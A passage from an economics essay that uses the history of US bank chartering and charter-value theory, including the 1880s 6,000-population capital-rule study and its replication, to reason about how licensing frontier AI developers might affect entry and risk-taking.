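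Chartering slowed in the second half of 1964. The OCC explained that it sometimes had to pause chartering in a market so that new banks there could grow to an efficient size. Then in January 1965 the San Francisco National Bank failed, less than three years after it opened. Its president had moved loan fees into his own account and gambled heavily in Las Vegas. According to the OCC's own history, an examiner had wanted to report the fees to federal prosecutors in 1964, but the letter sat for nine months. A Senate subcommittee called Saxon to defend the chartering policy, and by 1966 the entry rate had returned to its level before he took office.

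Entry picked up again in 1968, and from 1962 to 1983 new banks opened at about the same average rate as from 1921 to 1935. Congress had not repealed the needs test, so either officials were applying it more leniently or a growing economy had made banking attractive enough to offset it. Saxon's first three years suggest that the officials mattered a good deal.

### The missing banks after 2010

Founders opened an average of more than 130 banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed new regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had tightened the rules for banks in general, and in 2009 the FDIC had lengthened the period of special supervision for new banks from three years to seven. But the economy was also weak, and interest rates were close to zero.

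Adams and Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, tried to separate these causes in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014). They used data on every American county in every year from 1976 to estimate how the number of new banks depended on the county's population and income and on the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. They also included a term, applied from 2010, for everything else that changed after the crisis. For the shorter period since 1999, they could add local unemployment and credit records.

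For 2006, a good year, the model gives 136 new banks. With the economy and interest rates of 2013, but without the unexplained change of 2010, it gives 34, so economic conditions alone would have cut the number by 75 per cent. With the economy of 2006 and the unexplained change, it gives 9, a fall of 94 per cent.

These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because either cause could have stopped the same founder. A weak economy leaves a quarter of the founders, and the change of 2010 leaves about 6 per cent of that quarter, or about two banks a year. Regulation may therefore have caused more than the quarter of the decline that the weak economy doesn't explain. Adams and Gramlich say that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93 per cent of the decline, because they cannot tell which effects the 2010 term captures.

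Other evidence suggests that regulation was not the only cause of the decline in new banks. Low interest rates hurt new banks more than old ones, because new banks have no older loans still paying higher rates and keep about a fifth of their assets in overnight loans to other banks. Existing banks also opened far fewer branches in new areas from about the same time, although the FDIC's seven-year rule did not apply to them. In most variants of the model, economic conditions account for 61 to 86 per cent of the decline.

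Interest rates have since risen, which allows a test that Adams and Gramlich could not run. By the summer of 2023 the Federal Reserve's rate was above 5 per cent, about where it had been in 2006. The OCC received five applications that year and one the next. This fits the model, which predicts only about nine new banks a year in good conditions as long as the change of 2010 persists. It also suggests that the 2010 term was not capturing the effect of near-zero interest rates.

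The seven-year rule cannot explain much either. The FDIC went back to three years in April 2016, the Business Observer reported, but applications to the OCC rose only from one that year to five in 2018. The cost of getting approval is a more likely explanation. *How to encourage de novo bank formation*, from the small banks' lobby ICBA, puts the capital needed to open a bank at $25 million to $30 million, up from $7 million to $9 million before the crisis. The lobby wants easier rules and may overstate the increase, but even half of it would deter many local founders. Economists have measured the effect of such costs more directly for the nineteenth century, when the capital founders needed rose sharply at certain town populations.

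In 2024, Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, pointed to "charter strip" deals, in which investors buy a bank mainly to get its charter (S&P Global, 2025). These deals suggest that new charters are expensive or slow to get, since investors would otherwise have little reason to pay extra for an existing one.

### The recovery of 2025 and 2026

The OCC received 40 charter applications between January 2025 and early August 2026, 22 of them in 2026. The 2026 pace looks close to a full recovery to the 2000 to 2007 level of about 48 a year, but over half of the 40 applicants plan to work with digital assets, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Gould Discusses Digital Asset Innovation, GENIUS Next Steps* (2026). Congress gave such firms a new reason to want a charter in 2025, when it passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against the dollar. American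 Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026) adds that some firms are hurrying to apply while the administration is receptive.

Excluding digital-asset applicants, the OCC has received fewer than 20 applications in 19 months, or about 12 a year. That is well above the three or four a year it received from 2011 to 2024, so friendlier officials may well have made a difference. But it is only about a quarter of the rate before the crisis.

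Openings lag further behind. Reosti (2026), in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*, counted seven new banks nationwide by mid-September, with two more due within months. In each business cycle from 1960 to the financial crisis, openings peaked at around 2.5 per cent of existing banks, which today would mean about 110 a year. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reports research that found the decline began well before 2008 and predicted no return to the old level even after sharp deregulation.

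Strict licensing seems to have cut new bank entry by about half in periods when many people wanted to open banks. After 2010 several obstacles arrived together, so researchers still cannot say how many founders the licence alone would have stopped.

### Which AI developers a licence would stop

With AI, the estimate can start from better information, because the American firms that have entered so far did so without a licence.

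On a strict count, three companies are at the frontier in December 2026: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A looser count adds Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each of the seven has, directly or through a subsidiary, signed the White House accord or agreed to let the government test its models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as AI start-ups, in 2015, 2021 and 2023. Even with no licence required, a start-up has joined this group only about once every four years.

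Money is the obvious reason so few firms train frontier models. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in S. 2938, would take about 83 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at a third of their top speed, which would cost about $170 million at $2 per chip-hour. Finishing in 90 days would take nearly 39,000 chips. Newer chips are faster, but the final run is only part of the cost. A developer also pays for experiments and for the few people with the necessary skills. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

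If applying for a licence cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, the expense would hardly matter to a firm already spending hundreds of millions. Delay could matter much more, because a model that was at the frontier when its developer applied would be well behind after an 18-month wait, whereas a bank's business plan would still be usable. Officials could also keep out a rich newcomer by refusing it a licence or by demanding a safety record that only incumbents could have.

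The need for chips and talent keeps out new frontier firms today more than any likely application fee would. A licence could still have a large effect on the few firms that get past those obstacles, as with the new banks after 2010. If the cost of training stops 95 of every 100 would-be developers and a licence would stop half of any group, the licence cuts entry from five firms to two or three, even though cost accounts for nearly all the firms kept out. If training became much cheaper, the licence would be the main obstacle.

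Nobody could measure this effect quickly. If a start-up reaches the frontier on average once every four years, the chance of seeing none in five years is about 29 per cent. If a licence halved that rate, the chance would rise to 54 per cent. A legislator who reviewed the law after five years and found no new entrants would therefore have little evidence of whether the licence had kept firms out.

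The application would be a much larger share of costs for followers, the firms that build capable models some way behind the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. The same $10 million application would have nearly tripled that cost. Whether followers need a licence depends on the threshold. By outside estimates, V3 took about a third of 10^25 operations, so it would have fallen below the thresholds proposed by ControlAI and by Sanders and Casar. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would require far more firms to apply, and the fixed cost would stop many of them.

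Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it, and they can't recall copies once people have downloaded them. If a regulator applied the shutdown procedures in ControlAI's training licence to those copies, it would exclude every open-weight developer above the threshold, including large companies that could easily afford to apply. People could still download models published abroad.

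Followers could also avoid applying by training slightly smaller models. A regulator could check for this by counting the models just below the threshold before and after the licence begins. A new cluster there would suggest that the licence was affecting developers who never applied, whom a count of refusals would miss.

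## Why protection from rivals could make a firm more careful, or less

Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether the extra profit from a protected licence makes a firm safer, nearly always using banks as their example.

### What the owners stand to lose

Suppose a licensed firm can either play safe or gamble. A bank might gamble by putting its deposits into the property scheme described earlier, and an AI developer by releasing a model before finishing the tests. Playing safe earns the firm s this year. The gamble earns g, which is more than s, if it succeeds. With probability q it fails, and then the firm earns nothing and the regulator takes away its licence. V is the value of the licence, not counting this year's profit.

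A firm that plays safe has s + V at the end of the year. A firm that gambles has g + V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so on average it has (1 − q)(g + V). The owners therefore prefer to play safe when

s + V ≥ (1 − q)(g + V),

which rearranges to

V ≥ ((1 − q)g − s) / q.

The top of the fraction is the firm's average gain from gambling this year. It is divided by q because only some gambles make the firm lose its licence.

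Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm earns 4 this year if it plays safe and 6 if it gambles and succeeds. The gamble fails one time in ten, and the firm then earns nothing and loses its licence. Gambling brings in 5.4 on average, 1.4 more than playing safe, so the licence must be worth at least 14 to restrain the firm. If protection from rivals makes the licence worth 20, the firm's earnings and licence together are worth 24 if it plays safe and 23.4 on average if it gambles, so it plays safe. If rivals then enter and the value of the licence falls to 10, the totals are 14 for playing safe and 14.4 for gambling, so it gambles.

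Entry would probably also reduce this year's profit. If the owners discount future profits at 20 per cent a year, a licence worth 20 implies profits of 4 a year, and a licence worth 10 implies profits of 2. Rivals who halve the licence's value therefore also cut this year's profit by 2. If they cut the winnings from the gamble by 2 as well, the threshold rises from 14 to 16, because a firm whose gamble fails has no profit left for rivals to cut.

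The argument depends on limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they have put into a firm. Suppose the failed gamble does 30 of damage to other people. Counting that damage, the gamble is worth 2.4 on average, well below the 4 from playing safe, but the owners don't count it because they don't have to pay for it. If they did, they would never take this gamble, whatever their licence was worth. The fear of losing a licence worth 20 works like a fine of 20 on failure, which is less than the damage but enough to deter the gamble here.

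By the same formula, the owners in the property scheme would gamble unless their charter was worth at least $20 million, twice what a local monopoly was worth to the small-town bank. The threshold also rises steeply as q falls, which matters for very unlikely disasters.

### How economists came to the argument

American banks had been insured for about half a century before failures became common again in the 1980s, averaging roughly 130 a year between 1982 and 1991. Early models of deposit insurance don't explain this delay. They covered a single period, after which the bank closed, and in such a model an insured bank should take all the risk it can.

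Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that these models ignored the possible loss of the charter. The prospect of losing a valuable charter can make a bank extremely cautious, but the less the charter is worth, the more likely the bank is to take risks. Marcus warned that the deregulation then under way, by making entry easier, could cause more insolvencies unless the government offset its effects. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same reasoning to explain actual bank failures, arguing that competition had reduced charter values and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. Keeley tested this explanation against data on American banks.

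Marcus and Keeley both took the value of the charter as given. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, derived it from the bank's decisions over an unlimited future. Under perfect competition a bank earns no rent, so its charter is worth nothing and the threat of closure has no effect on it. Suarez also found that a bank switches abruptly from safe to risky behaviour. In the numerical example, a fall in the licence value from 20 to 15 changes nothing, but a fall from 15 to 13 makes a careful firm gamble. A regulator who eased entry a little each year might therefore see no harm for a long time and then a lot of harm at once.

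A valuable licence can make an insolvent firm less careful. If the firm will certainly close by playing safe, it has nothing to lose by gambling, and it keeps the licence if the gamble succeeds. The more the licence is worth, the more the firm wants to gamble. Economists call this gambling on resurrection. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, rule it out by assuming that the regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors. So for licence value to make firms careful, the regulator must identify insolvent firms and close them. An AI developer that is running out of money, or expects a competitor to take most of its customers, could be in a similar position without any regulator knowing.

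Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, compare the value of a bank's charter with the shortfall that the bank's failure would leave to the deposit insurer. When the charter is worth more than the shortfall, shareholders want the bank to be careful. Once the bank has taken on so much risk that the shortfall would be larger, they gain from more risk. A charter can therefore restrain a sound bank but not a shaky one.

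### Capital as a substitute for protection

Governments can also make owners careful by requiring them to put more of their own money into the firm. If the owners would lose capital of k in a failure, V + k must reach the threshold. In the example, the firm whose licence had fallen in value to 10 would play safe again if its owners had 4 of their own money at stake. Hellmann and colleagues therefore treat the value of a bank's charter, which they call its franchise, as a kind of intangible capital.

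Capital costs money, however, which reduces future profits and so the value of the licence. Suppose that each unit of capital costs the owners 0.1 a year more than it earns. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, that permanent cost lowers the value of the licence by 0.5. Each unit of capital then adds only 0.5 to what the owners would lose, so the firm needs 8 units instead of 4. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, each unit lowers the value of the licence by 2, which is more than the 1 of capital it puts at risk, so requiring more capital makes gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues derive this perverse result for banks that care enough about the future.

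Hellmann and colleagues propose a ceiling on the interest that banks may pay depositors, combined with a capital requirement. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on each extra dollar of deposits than a prudent bank does, so it can offer savers a better rate and draw deposits away from prudent rivals. A ceiling prevents this directly. Limiting the number of banks also raises franchise values, but the remaining banks can still bid up rates, so Hellmann and colleagues consider entry limits an inferior tool.

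They also suggest a licence fee. If opening a bank costs 5, new banks will keep arriving until a licence is worth only 5, below the 14 needed to keep a bank careful in the example. If the government adds a fee of 9, firms stop entering while a licence is still worth 14. The fee works by keeping other firms out. It does not make a bank careful by itself, since the owners have already spent the money and can't get it back by behaving well. Unlike a plain limit on the number of banks, the fee also gives the public some of the rent.

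Other models support combining protection with direct rules. Matutes and Vives (2000) conclude in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* that limits on deposit competition may be enough when depositors can see how risky a bank's investments are. When they cannot, the regulator may also need to restrict the investments. Outsiders can see even less of how carefully an AI developer works, so licence value alone would be a weak safeguard for AI.

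### When high prices make the customers riskier

All these models focus on how banks compete for deposits. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) added competition for borrowers and reached the opposite conclusion.

A business that borrows from a bank has limited liability too, and it usually knows more about its project than the bank does. Suppose its owner borrows $100 for either a safe project, which returns $120 for certain, or a risky one, which returns $123 four times in five and nothing otherwise. If the bank charges 7 per cent, the owner keeps $13 from the safe project and $12.80 on average from the risky one, and chooses the safe one. At 9 per cent the figures are $11 and $11.20, and the owner chooses the risky one, because the owner always pays the extra $2 of interest on the safe project but pays it on the risky one only when it succeeds.

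A bank with market power might still charge 9 per cent, even knowing that its borrowers will respond by taking more risk. Suppose it pays insured depositors 4 per cent and its borrowers all succeed or fail together. At 7 per cent, the borrowers choose safe projects and the bank earns a certain $3 on each $100 it lends. At 9 per cent, they choose projects that succeed four times in five. The bank then earns $5 when they succeed, or $4 on average, because the insurer repays the depositors when the loans fail. The bank would therefore choose 9 per cent. If enough competitors open nearby, it has to return to 7 per cent, its borrowers go back to safe projects, and the bank becomes safer too.

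The bank in Boyd and de Nicoló's model has no charter to protect because it operates for only one period. If the bank in this example had a charter worth more than $5 for each $100 lent, it would charge 7 per cent even without competitors. Charter value can therefore outweigh the borrower effect. Which is stronger in practice depends on how much the charter is worth and how strongly borrowers react to the rate.

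In a later model, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007, *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*) let banks buy safe government bonds as well as make loans. They still find that more banks mean less risk of failure, provided there are enough banks. When there are very few, the banks may hold only bonds, in which case they cannot fail but also make no loans. They may do this because the rates they would want to charge would drive borrowers into projects that hardly ever succeed.

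De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, an earlier version of their 2005 argument, blamed the charter value literature for making regulators and central bankers wary of competition and encouraging them to respond to instability by letting banks merge.

The borrower effect seems to have no close counterpart among AI developers. A company that sells access to a model does not lend to its customers, and its survival doesn't depend on whether their projects succeed. High prices might have a loosely similar effect by sending customers to cheaper and less careful suppliers, including those that publish open-weight models abroad.

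### Why the effect may be U-shaped

In 2010 the economists David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed that Boyd and de Nicoló's result depends on all borrowers failing together. Usually some borrowers fail while others pay, and a bank covers its losses on the bad loans with interest from the good ones. Competition lowers the rate borrowers pay, which makes them safer but leaves the bank with less interest to cover its losses.

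A hypothetical bank has no capital of its own and has made 100 equal loans with depositors' money, on which it pays 4 per cent interest. A failed loan returns nothing. The failure rates in the second column are invented, but they fall as the interest rate on loans falls, as Boyd and de Nicoló would expect.

| Rate on loans | Chance that each loan fails | Failed loans the bank can survive | Chance that the bank fails if loans fail independently | Chance that the bank fails if all loans fail together |
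|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3% | 4 | 18% | 3% |
| 7% | 1% | 2 | 8% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0 | 55% | 0.8% |

When all loans fail together, the interest margin makes no difference, and the bank gets safer as competition pushes the loan rate down. When loans fail independently, the first cut in the rate makes the bank safer because far fewer borrowers fail, but the second makes it much more dangerous because one bad loan is now enough to make it fail. Real loans lie somewhere between these cases. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the risk of failure generally follows a U shape, falling as banks are added to a market with few of them and rising as more are added to an already competitive one.

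If they are right, whether easing entry is safe depends on how many firms the market already has. Only the part of their argument about margins applies easily to AI, and it works differently there. A bank that cannot cover its losses has by definition failed, whereas an AI developer that goes bankrupt mostly hurts its investors and staff. Thin margins in AI would be dangerous mainly if developers cut safety work to save money.

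### Easy credit, a quiet life and rescue

Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019) argue in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* that high profits also let a bank borrow more, and so gamble on a larger scale. Suppose, in the first numerical example, that the protected firm can borrow enough to raise its winnings from the gamble from 6 to 8. The threshold rises from 14 to 32, so a licence worth 20 no longer restrains the firm. The same could happen to an AI developer if its protection from competition led investors to fund a much bigger training run than the developer could otherwise afford.

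The arguments so far assume that managers work hard for the firm's owners, but in a protected firm they may not. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", a line Ennis quotes in an essay on hospitals. Berger and Hannan (1998), in *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, looked for evidence of this among American banks. They were concerned that firms facing little competition let their costs rise instead of collecting the full profit, and that their managers spend money on things they like.

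Slackness of this kind could easily extend to safety. A loan officer who faces no pressure may stop reading borrowers' accounts, and an engineer at an AI company may stop looking closely at test results that are nearly always fine. These employees have not decided to gamble, and they do not own the licence. But slack firms may also be slow to launch new products, including dangerous ones, so slackness does not always raise risk.

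Protection can also leave a market with a few very large firms that a government may be afraid to let fail. Suppose that, with probability b, the government rescues the firm after a failed gamble and lets its owners keep the licence. The owners then lose the licence only when the gamble fails and no rescue comes, so the threshold becomes 14 / (1 − b). If they expect a rescue half the time, the threshold doubles to 28, and the licence worth 20 again fails to restrain them. Park and Peristiani likewise expect large banks to gain more from being able to pass losses to others, because regulators treat them as too big to fail. Matutes and Vives see the large sums that governments spend on rescuing banks as a sign of how much damage those governments expect a failure to do.

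How much a rescue weakens owners' caution depends on whom it saves. Federal officials rescued Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, in 1984. Its shareholders eventually lost everything, but its depositors lost nothing, even on deposits far above the insurance limit. After that, the owners of other large banks had no reason to feel safer, but large depositors had less reason to watch what their banks were doing.

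A regulator of frontier AI developers might face this problem even if it never spent money on a rescue. If only two companies held licences, and hospitals and government departments relied on their models, withdrawing one licence would cut off many of those users. The regulator would be reluctant to do that, and both companies would know it. In the formula, b would then be the chance that the regulator backs down. Restricting entry would make each licence more valuable, but it would also make the threat to withdraw it less believable.

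### What each theory predicts when entry is eased

Several of these theories predict that easier entry makes banks safer, so a researcher who finds that result still has to work out which one explains it. The last column lists other changes that would help tell the theories apart.

| Theory | What easier entry does | Predicted effect on bank risk | What else should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter value (Marcus; Keeley) | Lowers the value of a charter | Rises, perhaps suddenly | Banks hold less capital and buy riskier assets |
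| Borrowers' choices (Boyd and de Nicoló) | Lowers the interest that borrowers pay | Falls | Fewer borrowers default |
| U-shape (Martinez-Miera and Repullo) | Makes borrowers safer but thins the bank's margin | Falls where banks are few, rises where they are many | Defaults and profit margins both fall |
| Borrowing limits (Martynova and colleagues) | Lowers profits, so lenders advance less | Falls | Banks borrow less for risky investments |
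| Quiet life (Berger and Hannan) | Forces managers to work harder | Probably falls | Operating costs fall |
| Too big to fail (Park and Peristiani) | Shrinks the largest banks, if the newcomers take their customers | Falls | Large depositors demand higher interest from big banks |

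## Testing the link between competition and bank failure

Comparing places with many banks to places with few can't show which of these theories is right. A booming town attracts new banks, and few of its banks fail while the boom lasts, so competition would look safe there even if it made banks a little more reckless. Economists have therefore looked for changes in the law that gave some banks more rivals for reasons unrelated to how the banks or their customers were doing.

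Researchers testing this link have many bank failures to study. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) find that 19 per cent of the national banks that existed from 1863 to 1934 failed at some point, as did 13 per cent of all commercial banks from 1935 to 2023.

### Charter values from 1970 to 2003

Keeley, who blamed the bank failures of the 1980s on falling charter values, tested that explanation on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent firms of banks, using data from 1970 to 1986. Charters have no quoted price, so Keeley inferred their value from share prices. Suppose a bank's books show $100 million of assets and $94 million of debts, which leaves its owners $6 million. If investors value its shares at $9 million, they must believe the bank has something worth $3 million that the books leave out, which could include protection from rivals.

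Charter values fell as competition grew, and banks with lower charter values held less capital. They also paid higher interest on deposits above the insurance limit, which suggests that large depositors considered them riskier.

The evidence on capital is weaker than it looks, because Keeley measured capital at market value too. If the shares in the example drop from $9 million to $6 million, the bank's capital falls from 8.7 to 6 per cent of its value, although its managers have done nothing. The evidence on interest rates doesn't have this problem. But a low share price can also reflect bad management, which would make a bank risky with or without new competitors.

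Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, repeated the exercise for 1986 to 2003. In the earlier part of that period, banks with more valuable charters clearly took less risk. Later the link weakened, even though the average charter had become much more valuable.

Furlong and Kwan attribute this to higher capital and closer supervision. A 1991 law required the FDIC to step in earlier when a bank's capital ran down and to charge riskier banks more for insurance. Under the formula in the previous section, a more valuable licence adds little when capital alone is nearly enough to keep owners careful.

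The source of the value had also changed. Size and low running costs best explained which banks had valuable charters in these years, and ordinary lending explained little. The ten largest bank companies held 61 per cent of the industry's assets in 2004, up from 35 per cent in 1992. By then a high share price was no longer good evidence that a bank's rivals had trouble entering the market.

### A line at 6,000 people

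A better test comes from the nineteenth century. From the Civil War until 1913 the United States had national banks but no central bank and no federal deposit insurance, so a banker in trouble could not expect a rescue. A national bank could have only one office, which meant it competed mostly with the other banks in town.

Founders of a national bank had to put up at least $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a town of up to 50,000 and $200,000 anywhere larger. The minimum was a fixed sum that did not rise with the bank's loans, so once the bank was open it could take as many deposits as people would give it. The rule did raise the cost of entry. About two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum, which suggests that many founders would have put in less if they could. According to the Cato Institute's *How Important Are Banks for Development?*, hundreds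 of smaller banks opened within two years after Congress cut the minimum for small towns in 1900.

The capital needed to open a bank depended on the town's population in the latest census, so the requirement could change only once a decade. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, and the minimum for a new bank there rose from $50,000 to $100,000 when the 1880 count came out. Banks already open in Charlotte did not have to raise more capital. This gave researchers a rare case of a rule that protected existing banks without changing the requirements those banks had to meet.

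Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used this rule to study about 2,400 incumbent banks in nearly 1,700 towns. They collected the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and followed the incumbents for ten years after each of the 1870, 1880 and 1890 censuses. Every town had at least one national bank and had fewer than 6,000 people at the previous census. More than 95 per cent of the towns had only one or two national banks.

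A town that has grown to 9,000 people differs from a town of 3,000 in all sorts of ways. A town of 6,100 has hardly any reason to differ from a town of 5,900, apart from the price of opening a bank. So Carlson and colleagues draw one line through the results for towns below 6,000 and another through the results for towns above it, and measure the gap where the two lines meet the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In symbols,

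y = α + β₁D + β₂(p − 6,000) + β₃D(p − 6,000) + error,

where y is the outcome, such as the number of new banks, p is the town's population, and D is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. At p = 6,000 the second and third β terms vanish, so β₁ is the jump that the higher entry price seems to cause. Towns close to the line count for more than distant ones, and towns beyond a certain distance don't count at all.

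Towns on either side of the population line looked alike beforehand. Within 1,000 people of it, the study has 196 cases below and 120 above. Both groups averaged 1.6 national banks and had gained 0.7 in the previous decade, and 97 per cent of towns in each had a railway. Farming was the exception, as counties with towns just above the line already had about 14 per cent fewer farms.

The figures changed between the 2019 draft by Carlson and colleagues and the published article. The table gives both sets, which compare towns where entry was harder with towns where it was easier.

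| Outcome over ten years | 2019 draft | Published in 2022 | Average in the published sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.25 to 0.3 fewer | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth of incumbents' loans | 13 to 15 points lower | 12 to 15 points lower | 27% |
| Share of incumbents that failed | About 5 points lower | 7 to 9 points lower | 4% |
| Incumbents' capital as a share of assets | 4 to 5 points higher | About 3 points higher | 29% |
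| Farm output per person in the county | $15 to $18 lower | $9 to $12 lower | $63 |

The higher capital requirement nearly stopped entry. In the 2019 draft, towns just below the population cutoff gained an average of about 0.35 national banks in a decade, compared with about 0.1 in towns just above it.

The estimated 8-point fall in the failure rate can exceed the 4 per cent average because the average covers all the towns in the study, including many small ones, while the estimate applies only at the 6,000 line. Taken literally, the published estimate means that at least 7 per cent of incumbents failed in towns just below the line and almost none in towns just above it.

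That estimate rests on few failures. About 1,100 cases lie close enough to the line to count. If those banks failed at the average rate, there were about 45 failures among them, many of them probably in the panics of 1873 and 1893. The size of the estimate is also uncertain, though its direction stayed the same. It rose from 5 points in the 2019 draft to 6 in slides that Carlson and colleagues presented in December 2020, and to 7 to 9 in print.

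### The threat of a rival was enough

Even in towns where no new bank ever opened, incumbents' loans grew 14 to 18 points more slowly where entry was harder. The difference appeared soon after the census results, before a newcomer would have had much time to open. The likely explanation is that banks in towns below the line lent freely to keep customers whom a new bank might want, and banks in towns above the line no longer had to.

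If AI developers behave like this, a licence would begin to affect incumbents when the law passed, even if no regulator ever refused anyone.

Protected banks were also about 8 percentage points less likely to hold much property seized from borrowers who had defaulted, and they relied less on deposits. The charter value theory predicts that protected banks will have more capital and safer loans. The findings fit poorly with Boyd and de Nicoló's theory and with the U shape, since both predict that a new rival would make banks safer in towns with only one or two banks.

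Owners of national banks also had more to lose than most shareholders do now. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the book value of their shares out of their own pockets. By the reasoning in the previous section, that should have discouraged gambling on both sides of the line, yet competition still seems to have made a difference.

Carlson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Founders who could not afford a national charter might have taken a state one, which usually cost less, but the number of new state banks did not change detectably at the threshold. When they tested false thresholds of 4,500 and 7,500 people, the drop in entry disappeared. They also found no sign that anyone had manipulated census counts around the real threshold.

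They could not rule out that incumbents above the line were reacting to the prospect of larger rivals as well as fewer. A newcomer there had to bring at least $100,000 in capital, so it would usually be a bigger bank.

### What the protection cost

Slower lending hurt the towns. Banks near the line held about $235,000 in loans on average. If a protected bank's loans grew 13 percentage points less over the decade, it ended up lending very roughly $35,000 less than it otherwise would have. For every 100 protected banks, that is $3.5 million less lending, compared with about eight fewer failures. Those eight banks held about $200,000 of deposits each, or $1.6 million in all. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a loan that nobody made costs the borrower only what the project would have earned, and depositors in a failed bank could usually expect some of their money back.

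Farm output per person was also about a sixth lower, and there were roughly 11 fewer farms per 1,000 people, against an average of 86. Manufacturing capital per person was lower too, but the value of manufacturing output and the number of factories did not clearly differ.

The estimated effect on farm output seems too large. A quarter of a bank per town is a small change, and the figures cover whole counties, many of which had other towns with banks. The earlier comparison of towns also showed that some counties already had a shortage of farms before the rule. But when a later team adjusted for each county's earlier farm figures, the estimated damage grew.

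### Checking the result

In *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth"* (2023), Calef, Chzhen and colleagues reran the original study's code for the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published research. They reproduced every table except for a small discrepancy in one on manufacturing, which they traced to a coding error involving one town, Fredericksburg. A March 2024 update kept the same conclusion.

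They then varied the choices that Carlson and colleagues had made.

When Calef and colleagues allowed for the growth of local farming and manufacturing, the drop in entry shrank from about 0.25 banks per town to between 0.13 and 0.21, and most of the estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the reason is that the software then chose a much narrower band of towns, which in one version cut the number of cases below the line from 441 to 142.

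The finding of slower loan growth was more fragile. Carlson and colleagues had replaced the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end with less extreme ones. When Calef and colleagues dropped those banks instead, the gap fell to between 7 and 11 points and was nearly always statistically insignificant. A few banks that grew unusually fast or slowly therefore account for much of the result.

The graphs were also fragile. When Calef and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines, and used only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people, the jump in new banks at the threshold changed direction. Curves fitted to so few points easily change shape, so this reversal is less damaging than it seems.

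The finding on bank failures matters most for licensing, but it has been checked least. The replication reproduced it exactly but did not include the variations used to check the other results.

Calef and colleagues judge the study robust with a few exceptions, and point out that extra controls matter less in this design than in most. That seems fair for the effect on entry, since founders tended to put in exactly the minimum capital and many small banks opened after 1900. The effect on failures is probably real, but 8 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

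### Letting banks open branches

American states later ran roughly the opposite experiment. Many had limited banks to one town or county, and most of those states removed the limits at different times between 1978 and 1992.

*Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1998) found that banks' loan losses and running costs fell sharply after a state allowed statewide branching, and fell less after it let in banks from other states. Borrowers got most of the savings through lower interest rates.

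More competition therefore seems to have gone with safer lending, the reverse of what happened in the towns of the 1880s. Jayaratne and Strahan think the main reason is that better banks took business from worse ones, so lending could have become safer even if individual banks became no more careful. An earlier version of their paper, *Entry restrictions, industry evolution and dynamic efficiency*, gave only limited support to the idea that competition itself had imposed discipline.

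A branching law admits rivals, but it also lets a bank spread its loans over many places. Suppose that each town has a 5 per cent chance of a bad year, in which a tenth of the money lent there is lost, and that banks have capital equal to 5 per cent of their loans. A bank with one office fails whenever its town has a bad year, which is one year in 20 on average. A bank that lends equally in ten towns, whose bad years are unrelated, fails only if at least five of them have a bad year together, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000. Real towns often have bad years at the same time, so the gain in safety is smaller than this, but it could still hide an increase in recklessness caused by competition.

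Jayaratne and Strahan, in *The Benefits of Branching*, mention earlier researchers who blamed the old limits for small, poorly diversified banks that were vulnerable to runs and local losses. Strahan (2002), in *The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation*, found a similar benefit for whole states, whose economies suffered less from their own banks' capital losses once banks could operate across state lines.

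Branching reform also made it easier for one bank to buy another, so managers who ran a bank badly were more likely to lose control to a buyer. It set off a wave of mergers, in which politics played a part. The government insured deposits throughout the reform period, which it did not do in the 1880s.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, tried to isolate the effect of competition in the same reforms. They used when states opened their borders and the distances between states to estimate how exposed each bank was to new competitors. A bank near a state whose banks had just gained entry faced a stronger threat than one a thousand miles away. They found that banks facing a stronger threat took more risk. This agrees with Carlson and colleagues but not with a simple reading of Jayaratne and Strahan.

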